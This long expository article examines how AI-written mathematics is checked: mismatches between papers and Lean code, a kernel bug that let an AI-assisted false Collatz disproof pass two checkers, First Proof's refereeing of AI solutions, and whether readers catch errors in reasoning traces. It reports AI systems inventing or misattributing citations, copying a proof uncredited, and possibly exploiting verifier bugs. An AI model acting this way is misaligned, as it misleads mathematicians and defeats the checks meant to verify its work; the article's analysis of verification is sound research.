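A computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups is evidence that its definitions are not too narrow. If a mistake in the definition of the Monster had produced some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and Axiom's agents could not have proved it. But the proof does not rule out definitions that are too broad. If the definition of one family accidentally included every finite simple group, the classification would be trivial to prove. A human reader therefore has to look mainly for definitions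 that include too much.

In the thread that Rute started, Timothy Chow points out that many people can examine one formal statement of a famous conjecture, and a tool called Comparator can then confirm that a submitted proof proves exactly that statement. For an ordinary lemma in a preprint, he thinks it is very hard for the average referee to make sure that the Lean version matches the written version, even if the author cooperates.

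### Papers and code that disagree

OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers on October 6, 2026, and about 290 theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reported on Xena that in around 38 of these, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary itself impressive. He adds that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem, and his impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished.

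Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that a group at ETH Zurich, led by the computer scientist Martin Vechev, found inconsistencies between text and code when it audited papers from OpenAI and Axiom and 29 other AI-assisted proofs. Sometimes the code did not correctly state the main theorem, and in several cases it used a different method from the one in the paper.

If the Lean code states something weaker than a paper's main theorem, the main theorem has no formal proof. If the code proves the right statement by a different method, the theorem is proved, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument. Cole's article describes Buzzard's 38 cases as instances of the same problem and doesn't count the two kinds separately, so we can't tell from Vechev's audit how many theorems are in doubt.

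Formalizations often depart from their sources. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) presents a dataset of 4,076 such differences from 171 public Lean projects, about 24 per project. The researchers had already excluded projects with incomplete code or wrong statements. The paper describes AI models that spend millions of tokens trying to translate a proof word for word when this is impossible, then switch to a workaround, sometimes an entirely different proof. Axiom's agents recorded 34 places where they departed from the published proof for a better reason, and some of those places contained errors.

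The most prominent dispute is about OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up". In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do for every program. Their theorem covers all possible texts at once, so it doesn't show how often an AI mistranslates an ordinary paper.

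Bastounis and colleagues' objection to the Navier–Stokes proof concerns the written argument. They explain that an AI that only has to produce something Lean accepts can change the argument along the way, so a successful formalization does not show that the original argument was correct. The theorem can still be right, and Hales includes Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force in his list of formalized theorems.

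The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof matters most to someone who wants to adapt the written argument, as Baker's successors adapted his, because they would be relying on steps that Lean may never have checked.

Vechev's group built HumanLean to prevent such mismatches and to make formalizations easier to read. The group tested it by formalizing nine papers on various topics, and human reviewers found no mismatches. But a tool that produced mismatches in a quarter of papers would still pass a test of nine about one time in 13. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that turns whole papers into Lean projects. Every project compiled without a `sorry`, but the team still corrected the code by hand before releasing it.

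Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, was less worried about readability. Cole quotes him as saying that mistakes in stating problems are serious, but reports that he is less concerned when the code's argument differs from the paper's, because Lean checks every proof whether or not people can read it. He also questioned whether another AI tool is the solution. Vechev, however, considers readability very important. He says that many of these proofs have too few human experts to check them and are very hard to read because people did not write them.

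De Moura's view is consistent with Tao's warnings, which concern statements, axioms and tampering. A proof with no problems in any of these areas is just as reliable if it is unreadable. Readability matters for the statement and definitions, which a person has to understand, and for learning from the proof.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two of the three critics who attacked formal verification in 1979, think this concedes too much. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and warn that it uses up mathematicians' limited attention for vetting and absorbing new results. They object to the whole approach on grounds of specification, regress and utility. Buzzard's 38 cases support their worry about specification. Their worry about attention is also reasonable, but it applies less to a theorem like the Grothendieck counterexample, which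 one expert accepted in five minutes.

The topologist Benjamin Friedman takes a milder position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. Mathematicians also appeal to authority when they cite a journal article without reading its proof, but anyone with a big enough computer can rerun Lean. The size of the computer can be a real restriction. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

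### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Rerunning the check does not help if the kernel is wrong, as it was in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of a conjecture, made with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it, but it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, which should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so the same method could also have "proved" the conjecture.

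de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the failure to the way the kernel handled certain definitions. People define new types of object in Lean by listing the ways to build them. A tree, for instance, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, so the definition of "tree" refers to itself inside another type, "list". The kernel deals with this by generating an auxiliary type. Some types also have a parameter that none of their objects use, like a blank on a form that nobody reads. The kernel dropped any such parameter when it generated the auxiliary type and never checked what was in it. An invalid expression in that place could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

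Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because another part of the software checks that place first. The disproof used metaprogramming to send the definition straight to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the place that the kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the disproof had a different bug. It did not check the type name in a projection, an expression that picks out one component of an object, such as the first number of a pair. The disproof passed both checkers by putting a projection with a wrong type name in the place that the kernel skipped. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

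Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. In the release notes (Lean, 2026), they also told users who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda, and acknowledged that the bug worked even against Comparator.

Two checkers with unrelated bugs would rarely fail on the same ordinary proof. If each wrongly accepted one bad proof in 1,000 at random, both would accept only one in a million. But this calculation does not apply to a proof that a person or an AI has built to pass both. The Collatz disproof needed two bugs, and whoever builds such a proof can look for both.

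Lawrence Paulson, the logician who created Isabelle, blames Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and HOL Light start from a few basic rules and derive complicated types of object outside the kernel, so a mistake in those derivations cannot produce a false theorem. He notes that Isabelle has also had bugs that allowed false proofs, and he recommends HOL Light, which Hales's team used for the Kepler conjecture, or its relative HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is avoiding them. He also writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel.

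De Moura's report, published two days after Paulson's post, gives examples of a second checker catching errors. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and found several more programming mistakes. Nanoda, the second checker, caught all of them, and Lean's developers fixed them. So a second checker does help, although these examples came from a deliberate search for bugs.

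Bugs outside the kernel can also let an invalid proof pass. Lean lets an author use native evaluation, which runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a piece of text that was empty according to Lean's ordinary evaluator but not according to native evaluation. This contradiction could be used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory fault about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

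### Would an AI exploit such a bug on its own?

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the apparent cases as publicity stunts. Models can still rely on a bug without intending to. A contributor to the thread that Rute started recalls that some proofs in a 2025 paper on DeepSeek-Prover, an AI that writes Lean proofs, were invalid. In the version of Lean used for the paper, a command that searched for a useful theorem could fail and silently fill the gap with `sorry`. Listing the axioms would have exposed the gap.

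Breitner responded to kernel bugs by supervising Claude as it wrote a kernel called con-leche and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so its algorithm cannot accept a proof of `False` if set theory is consistent. Lean has included con-leche and three other extra kernels since October 2026, and users can run them all on a project with one command (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it.

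Even con-leche depends on other software. The official kernel checked the proof of con-leche's consistency, and a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche's code into a program could still make it accept a false theorem. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with a different compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. For a false theorem to pass both versions, the two compilers would probably need the same bug.

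Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But one recent project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura reports that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to developments that large.

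## How well do expert referees judge proofs written by AI?

In 2026 a project called First Proof asked expert referees to grade proofs written by AI and published their reports. The mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams lead it.

The first batch, in February 2026, had no referees. The organizers posted ten research problems, gave the public a week to try them with AI, and left people to discuss the answers informally. Abouzaid said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the round showed how difficult it can be to check the results, because the AI made mistakes that no person who knew the vocabulary would make. Some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, so the organizers switched to formal refereeing.

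### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new procedure. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research, in fields from computability theory to metric geometry. They had solved each one in at most eight pages and had not made the solution public. In a trial beforehand with a 30-minute limit, several AI models solved none of the ten.

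The organizers then tested four systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to split up a problem and check the work. A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus built ProofCouncil, a UCLA team built the Moonshot Harness, and a Princeton team built Momus. Each system had 24 hours, no human help and a limit of 12 pages per solution. A technical fault kept ProofCouncil from producing a solution to one problem, which left 39 solutions.

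Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June. The organizers gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide which system had written them. Two or three referees read each solution and chose one of four grades:

- essentially flawless, if they had only stylistic objections;
- minor revisions, if an expert could readily correct the few errors;
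- major revisions, if the proof had a flaw that would take significant work to fix;
- reject, if the strategy was not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked where the boundaries between grades lay. The editors told them to imagine another expert fixing the error or gap. If the referee would not need to see the correction, the grade was minor revisions, and otherwise it was major revisions. The editors also said that a correct and comprehensible solution should never get less than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The mathematicians who read calculus arguments for Inglis and Alcock had no such rules, and they disagreed about what a proof may leave out.

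If the referees worked eight-hour days, they spent about four to six hours on each solution. Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported spending an average of eight to ten hours on a journal paper, which is usually longer than one of these solutions.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
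| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 (estimated) |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

The organizers counted the top two grades as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus did worst, but its developers reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run.

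All three referees called the AI's proof for Problem 5 essentially flawless. The problem was about a heat equation with random noise and a sudden push wherever the temperature is exactly zero, and it asked whether the system can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil proved this by a different route and got a stronger intermediate result.

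The referees also gave credit to correct proofs that they disliked. They agreed that the Moonshot Harness's solution to problem 7 was not fit to publish, because it was far too long and relied on the word "admissible" without defining it. But its argument was correct, so they gave it minor revisions.

### How often referees disagreed

According to the editors' written summaries, all the referees gave the same grade to 21 of the 39 solutions. The summaries also describe disagreements over two solutions, both by ProofCouncil. One referee thought its solution to problem 1 was essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand.

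The other split was over problem 8, where ProofCouncil's proof had a major gap. It presented a key step as a known fact, but one of the two citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how to prove it. They came up with some ideas but could not settle whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected it.

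A later paper shows that the referees split at least two more times. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), who also include Abouzaid, used the referee reports to build a test for AI proof checkers. They removed one system whose proofs each had many errors, then kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct.

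The paper describes the 13 as solutions that every referee rated as requiring major revisions, but the editors gave that grade to only three of the 39 solutions. The numbers match if the team excluded Momus and counted rejections as major revisions, because the other three systems had exactly 13 solutions with one of those two grades. Ten of the 13 were rejections, including the disputed solution to problem 8. So the referees agreed that these proofs failed, but not always on how badly.

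The three remaining systems had 16 passing solutions, and the benchmark keeps only the three that every referee called essentially flawless. The editors gave that grade to five solutions, so at least one referee must have disagreed on each of the other two. The team dropped at least six solutions even though all their referees agreed on minor revisions. The benchmark therefore leaves out proofs with only a small, repairable flaw, which are the ones mathematicians find hardest to agree about.

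The referees thus disagreed on at least four of the 39 solutions, but no known disagreement was between a pass and a fail. Geist and colleagues found less agreement at a mathematics conference.

The agreement among First Proof's referees is also better evidence of accuracy than agreement usually is. In Löwe's model, agreement is weak evidence of how well referees detect errors, because referees also reject sound papers that they find unimportant. First Proof's referees, however, had to pass any correct and comprehensible solution. If each had often missed fatal flaws, they would often have disagreed about which solutions passed.

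That argument doesn't cover a flaw that every referee missed, and these referees had advantages in finding flaws that a journal referee doesn't have. They knew that AI had written the proofs, so they expected mistakes. They were in the same building and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics. At least some of them also knew the human solution, since one wrote that a submission contained "some of the ideas in the author's solution".

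### Careful in the easy parts

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that don't contain the claimed result. Problem 3 is a good example because part of it is simple enough to check here.

Suppose each shareholder in a company independently votes yes with probability p. Is the chance that the yes voters hold at least a fraction p of the shares always at least p, however the shares are divided? For p = 0.4 the answer is no. If three people hold equal shares, at least two must vote yes to reach 40 percent, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, less than 0.4. Similar examples rule out every other p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

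The hard part is proving the statement for p up to 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which has been open for almost 40 years. They suspected that reaching 1/3 might be as hard as proving that conjecture.

The Moonshot Harness and ChatGPT handled the easy part correctly. For the hard part, each relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published papers, but the referees could not find either lemma there. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the Moonshot Harness's lemmas, and one of ChatGPT's was a slightly stronger version of another open conjecture. All the referees rejected both solutions. ProofCouncil claimed much less, proving the statement only for p = 1/k, where k is a whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, which appears to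 be new. All three referees asked only for minor revisions to its proof.

Some of the other false citations were more blatant. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed this. On problem 10, Momus made up a definition and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting.

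ChatGPT's mistake on problem 5 was harder to see. ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that there can be exceptions if their total probability is zero. The problem was hard only because of those exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error, but all three referees rejected the solution.

The referees found missing or wrong references in at least 24 of the 39 solutions. In at least 13 of them, a citation was wrong, didn't support the claim or was invented. Others left out a source that the AI had evidently used. Problem 2 was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had proved in a recent paper. ProofCouncil followed his proof line by line in places, and even used his labels for points, without citing him. The editors wrote that a journal would probably have immediately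 rejected a human author's paper for this.

Human authors usually know which step is hard and spend pages on it, so their errors often survive in steps that look routine, such as Baker's claim about regions. But an AI may write out a trivial identity and then cover the key step in one sentence. For instance, the Moonshot Harness explained in its solution to problem 9 that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1.

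A referee who goes straight to the hard step is therefore well placed to catch an AI's errors, and most of the fatal errors in the second batch were there. Referees also save time by trusting citations, but this is much riskier with AI. They seldom look up every theorem cited in a human paper, but several solutions in the second batch failed because the AI cited a theorem that did not exist or misstated one that did.

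An author's reputation and good writing don't help referees judge a proof either. The referees found ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 lucid and readable, but its most important step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments.

Even correct AI proofs can be tiring to read. One referee called the Moonshot Harness's proof for problem 6 essentially flawless. The same referee warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and poorly motivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". None of the solutions to the two problems about shapes included a figure, though readers in those fields expect one.

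### Why wrong proofs now lose points

In the second batch, systems faced no penalty for submitting a wrong proof, but referees spent time checking it. The 22 failed solutions required between 44 and 66 referee reports. In at least five of these solutions, the AI stated somewhere in the text that its proof was incomplete.

OpenAI's team told ChatGPT in its prompt to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved", which may have discouraged such admissions. The editors' summaries don't mention an admission in any of ChatGPT's five failed solutions.

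According to First Proof's press release (2026), the organizers introduced negative scores for the third batch, in October 2026, to give systems a reason to leave a problem blank instead of answering wrongly. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.5. If a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, a system with a 30 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if it answers. Answering raises the expected score only if the system is more likely to be right than wrong.

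First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Siege, a new version of ProofCouncil, and two harnesses called MerLean and Humanize. Siege left five problems blank, which saved the referees 10 to 15 reports. An incentive to leave problems blank only works if the system can identify when it is likely to be wrong. The second batch suggests that AI sometimes can, since it flagged some of the gaps in its own proofs.

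Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University for two days and graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Humanize used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, and all of its submissions had major errors. Reviewers thought it was generally weaker than the best model of December 2025.

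The reviewers also gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. In the second batch, "minor revisions" could mean a mathematical slip or a correct proof without proper references, a difference that matters to a reader who wants to use the theorem. Correctness scores improved faster than those for exposition and attribution. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition.

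### 722 papers in one day

First Proof's problems had known solutions, and its organizers had recruited referees in advance. Neither was true of the 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they address 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent.

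OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the cause was a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument.

By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at the frontier. Counting the three withdrawals, people had found problems in 17 of the 722 papers, or 2.4 percent. That is far below the third that Lamport found in Bergman's reviews, but the figures are not comparable because Bergman had read every paper in his sample carefully, while most of OpenAI's papers had been public for four days and may not have had a careful reader yet.

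Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the results. Only people or other AI models could check the rest. Buzzard also found around 38 cases where the Lean code doesn't cover the paper's main theorem.

A Lean proof can save a lot of reading. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Anyone who reads those nine lines and reruns the check can rely on the theorem without reading the paper.

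When a paper has no Lean proof, a referee may also have to check the papers it depends on. Another paper in the release, 62 pages long, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. The sign error shows how a mistake in one paper can spread to others in the same release.

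Seventy-eight of the 372 results are counterexamples, which are often quick to confirm. The rest are general proofs, which take much longer to check.

### More proofs than referees

First Proof's 30 referees needed two days to judge 39 short solutions. At that pace, they would need about 37 working days for the 722 papers, or more than 1,100 days of expert time. This is an underestimate, because many of the papers are much longer than 12 pages and there are no known solutions to compare them with. Even with one referee per paper, spending the usual ten hours, refereeing the release would take about four years of full-time work.

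Producing the papers was much cheaper than checking them. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly valued at $100 to $1,000. Proofs of First Proof's shorter problems cost even less. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in the third batch cost $36 in total, or less than $4 each, and the time expert reviewers spent grading each one was worth much more.

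A Scientific American article warned that subtly wrong AI proofs may soon overwhelm the people available to check them, and the mathematician Daniel Litt told the magazine that people need to start thinking about this problem. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that editors and referees also have to work harder to detect poor scholarship in papers that people write with AI. Invented citations are obvious, but weak arguments and missing citations are harder to spot.

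Important results will probably still find readers. Within four days of OpenAI's release, somebody had replicated the Lean check of the zeta function paper, and the number theorist Frank Calegari had written about the result on his blog. Leech and colleagues quote him as calling it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Few of the other results will get this much attention, so the shortage of referees will mostly affect ordinary papers, which already had the fewest readers when people wrote them.

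AI checkers could do some of the reading. In the method that Barkallah and colleagues tested, a model first rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, so it never has to follow the whole proof at once. Another step collects the objections and picks out the ones that matter. For the First Proof solutions, the checker also looked up cited results and searched for counterexamples.

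The referees found 24 errors in the 13 flawed proofs. In a single run, the new method found 66 percent of them, or about 16, while a model that read each proof whole found 54 percent, or about 13. About three-quarters of each method's objections matched an error a referee had reported. The benchmark treats the referees' list as complete, so a real error that they missed would count as a false alarm if a checker found it.

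The checkers do worse on full-length papers. The same team collected 100 mathematics papers from arXiv whose authors had later corrected a specific error. With either method, a smaller model that checked each paper eight times still missed about 40 percent of the known errors. It also raised several objections per paper that matched none of the known errors, and an expert would have to check each one to find out whether it was right.

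## How does refereeing a proof differ from reading an AI's reasoning trace?

Most of the reasoning that AI models write is never refereed. Often the only person who reads a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before or with its answer, is the one who asked the question. The record of refereeing suggests that this person will often be misled, because if experts with months to read a proof miss errors in it, ordinary readers with minutes will surely miss errors in a trace.

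### From proofs to traces

The argument has four premises:

- Experts with months to read a proof still miss errors.
- They miss them because the errors are hard to find, even for someone who looks.
- A person reading a trace has less time and knows less than a referee.
- An error in a trace is at least as hard to find as an error in a proof.

The months a referee takes are mostly waiting time, since referees spend about ten hours on a typical paper. Trace readers spend much less time, but they read much shorter texts. Undergraduates in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) took about 65 seconds to check a solution of four to seven steps, or 9 to 16 seconds a step. Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians spent about 20 seconds a line on short proofs. The two kinds of reader therefore differ less in time per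 line than "months" and "minutes" suggest.

Experts miss some errors because the errors are hard to find, but many referees also skip routine-looking steps or trust a famous author. Only errors that careful readers miss, like Kempe's, support the argument about traces.

How much a reader must know to check an AI's reasoning trace depends on the problem. An undergraduate knows enough to check grade-school arithmetic. But people also ask AI about things they cannot work out themselves, and then they know far less about the subject than a referee would.

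### What a referee has that a trace reader lacks

A mathematician who signs a paper looks bad if it is wrong, and the referee can send them questions, as Katz did to Wiles. Nobody signs a reasoning trace, and although the reader can ask the model about a step, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) warn in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that language models answer confidently whether or not they are right, and that their false statements often sound just like their true ones.

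A model has a track record that is easier to measure than a mathematician's. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three leading models answer 79 hard physics questions, and 65 percent of the final answers were right. A reader can use that rate to judge how suspicious to be in general, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

A published proof is also a finished text, while a trace can be closer to scratch paper. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn finds even AI's finished solutions often cryptic and needlessly complicated. He says human work often goes through a similar stage, but mathematicians try hard to get past it.

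Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a flawed trace. Some complained that it was too long, and four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. One user started with the overall plan, another with the key assumptions, and a third with passages where the model repeated itself.

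A reasoning trace has the advantage of showing hesitation, whereas a mathematician deletes false starts before submitting a paper. In *ReTrace* (2025), a study of ways to display traces, some readers became more doubtful after seeing a model check itself repeatedly, but most said they became less doubtful.

Mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is correct, even if it takes decades. Outside mathematics, the right answer may be unclear. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test for AI, and found that 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Another question, about metal fatigue, needed a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that chose it would lose the point without making a mistake.

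Moral questions are even harder to judge. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people AI reasoning about social situations and counted a verdict as correct if it matched the label in an existing dataset. The paper acknowledges that such judgments can be ambiguous, so a reader who disagrees with the label may have a good reason.

Later use does less to expose errors in traces than in proofs. DeMillo and Lipton argue that mathematicians come to trust a result by reading, criticizing and reusing it, and that posting it online does not start this process. AI's published mathematics may not go through it, and an ordinary trace is even less likely to get a second reader. A month after OpenAI released its 722 papers, the set theorist Asaf Karagila wrote in *Blog posts from 2026* (2026) that most people he had talked to were in no particular rush to read them.

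On the other hand, people often use an AI's answer immediately, and a program that crashes exposes a mistake faster than any referee could. But using the answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it. In Yeadon and colleagues' collection, 24 of the 154 traces that reached the right final answer contained an error in their reasoning.

A trace may not show how the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimates the probability of a model's final answer after each written step. In one example, the probability passed 80 percent at step 2, but the answer did not appear in the trace until step 6. In another, it jumped from 12 to 67 percent between two steps, while the only work written down was substituting x = 3 into an equation.

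A referee can check whether a proof is valid without knowing how its author found it. A reader can check the argument in a reasoning trace the same way. But a reader who wants to know why the model gave its answer could check every line correctly and still get the wrong explanation, because the trace may not show how the model reached that answer.

### How often do readers find the error?

Trace readers are easier to test than referees, because researchers can plant an error in a short text and see who finds it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) did this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, using traces by OpenAI's GPT-5 that averaged about four steps and reached the right answer. They then put one wrong calculation or false premise into some of the traces, and showed them to 50 people recruited in university classes.

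When the trace was a plain sequence of steps, readers identified the faulty step 95.5 percent of the time and reported errors in only 7.7 percent of sound traces. With five other formats, they found between 52 and 91 percent of the errors. Readers thought the format that splits a problem into smaller ones made errors easiest to locate, but it produced the most false alarms, at 20.8 percent.

These figures probably overstate how well the readers spotted errors, because each person saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could compare versions. The study also had at most 50 judgments per format.

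In Zhou and colleagues' study, each undergraduate checked ten solutions to grade-school word problems and saw each problem only once. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. Students who read the solutions as plain text judged 73.5 percent of them correctly and named the wrong step 66.1 percent of the time. These readers were too trusting, since a student who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have judged 90 percent correctly. Students who saw the same reasoning as a diagram judged 85.6 percent correctly and named the wrong step 85.2 percent of the time.

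Palod and colleagues tested people who couldn't easily solve the problems themselves. They divided 125 high school graduates into five equal groups and gave each person eight questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants judged an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

The group that saw the full reasoning trace accepted 76 percent of the right answers and, judging from the paper's other figures, about 55 percent of the wrong ones. The group that saw only the answer accepted 61 percent of the right answers and about 53 percent of the wrong ones. The trace therefore made people more willing to accept right answers but did not help them reject wrong ones.

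People do much better on easier material. In the *ReTrace* study, readers of raw traces judged 17 of 18 answers correctly on simple questions with clear answers. Trained experts also did well in an older study, *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024). Faculty and graduate students spent about six minutes deciding whether each AI response contained an error. On a sample used to test their accuracy, three of them averaged 95.7 out of 100 on a score that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

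Readers' ability to catch errors seems to depend mostly on whether they could have solved the problem themselves. None of these studies tested ordinary readers on a trace anywhere near as long as a research proof.

### Three meanings of "standard"

When people call expert checking the standard for AI reasoning, they may mean a level of performance to beat, a procedure to copy, or a source of correct labels.

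Nobody has measured how many errors journal referees catch in long papers, so their performance cannot yet serve as a benchmark for other methods.

Palod and colleagues copied part of the refereeing procedure. Conference organizers sometimes ask reviewers to argue both for and against accepting a paper, so one group of participants saw AI-written arguments for and against the answer. This group rejected about 53 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 45 percent for participants who read the trace. But it also accepted fewer of the right answers, 68 percent instead of 76. Both groups judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly overall. The paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong, but these figures suggest that it mainly made them more suspicious.

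Researchers also need experts to provide labels for training and testing AI checkers. A label usually marks the first wrong step in an argument. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a step relies on an earlier false conclusion, it is hard to say whether the later step is itself wrong.

Annotators often disagree about which step contains the first error. In a trial by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators each marked the same 18 physics traces. Pairs agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86 percent of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43 percent of the time, or 64 percent counting neighboring steps as a match.

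Exploratory text caused the most disagreement. The researchers decided that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is.

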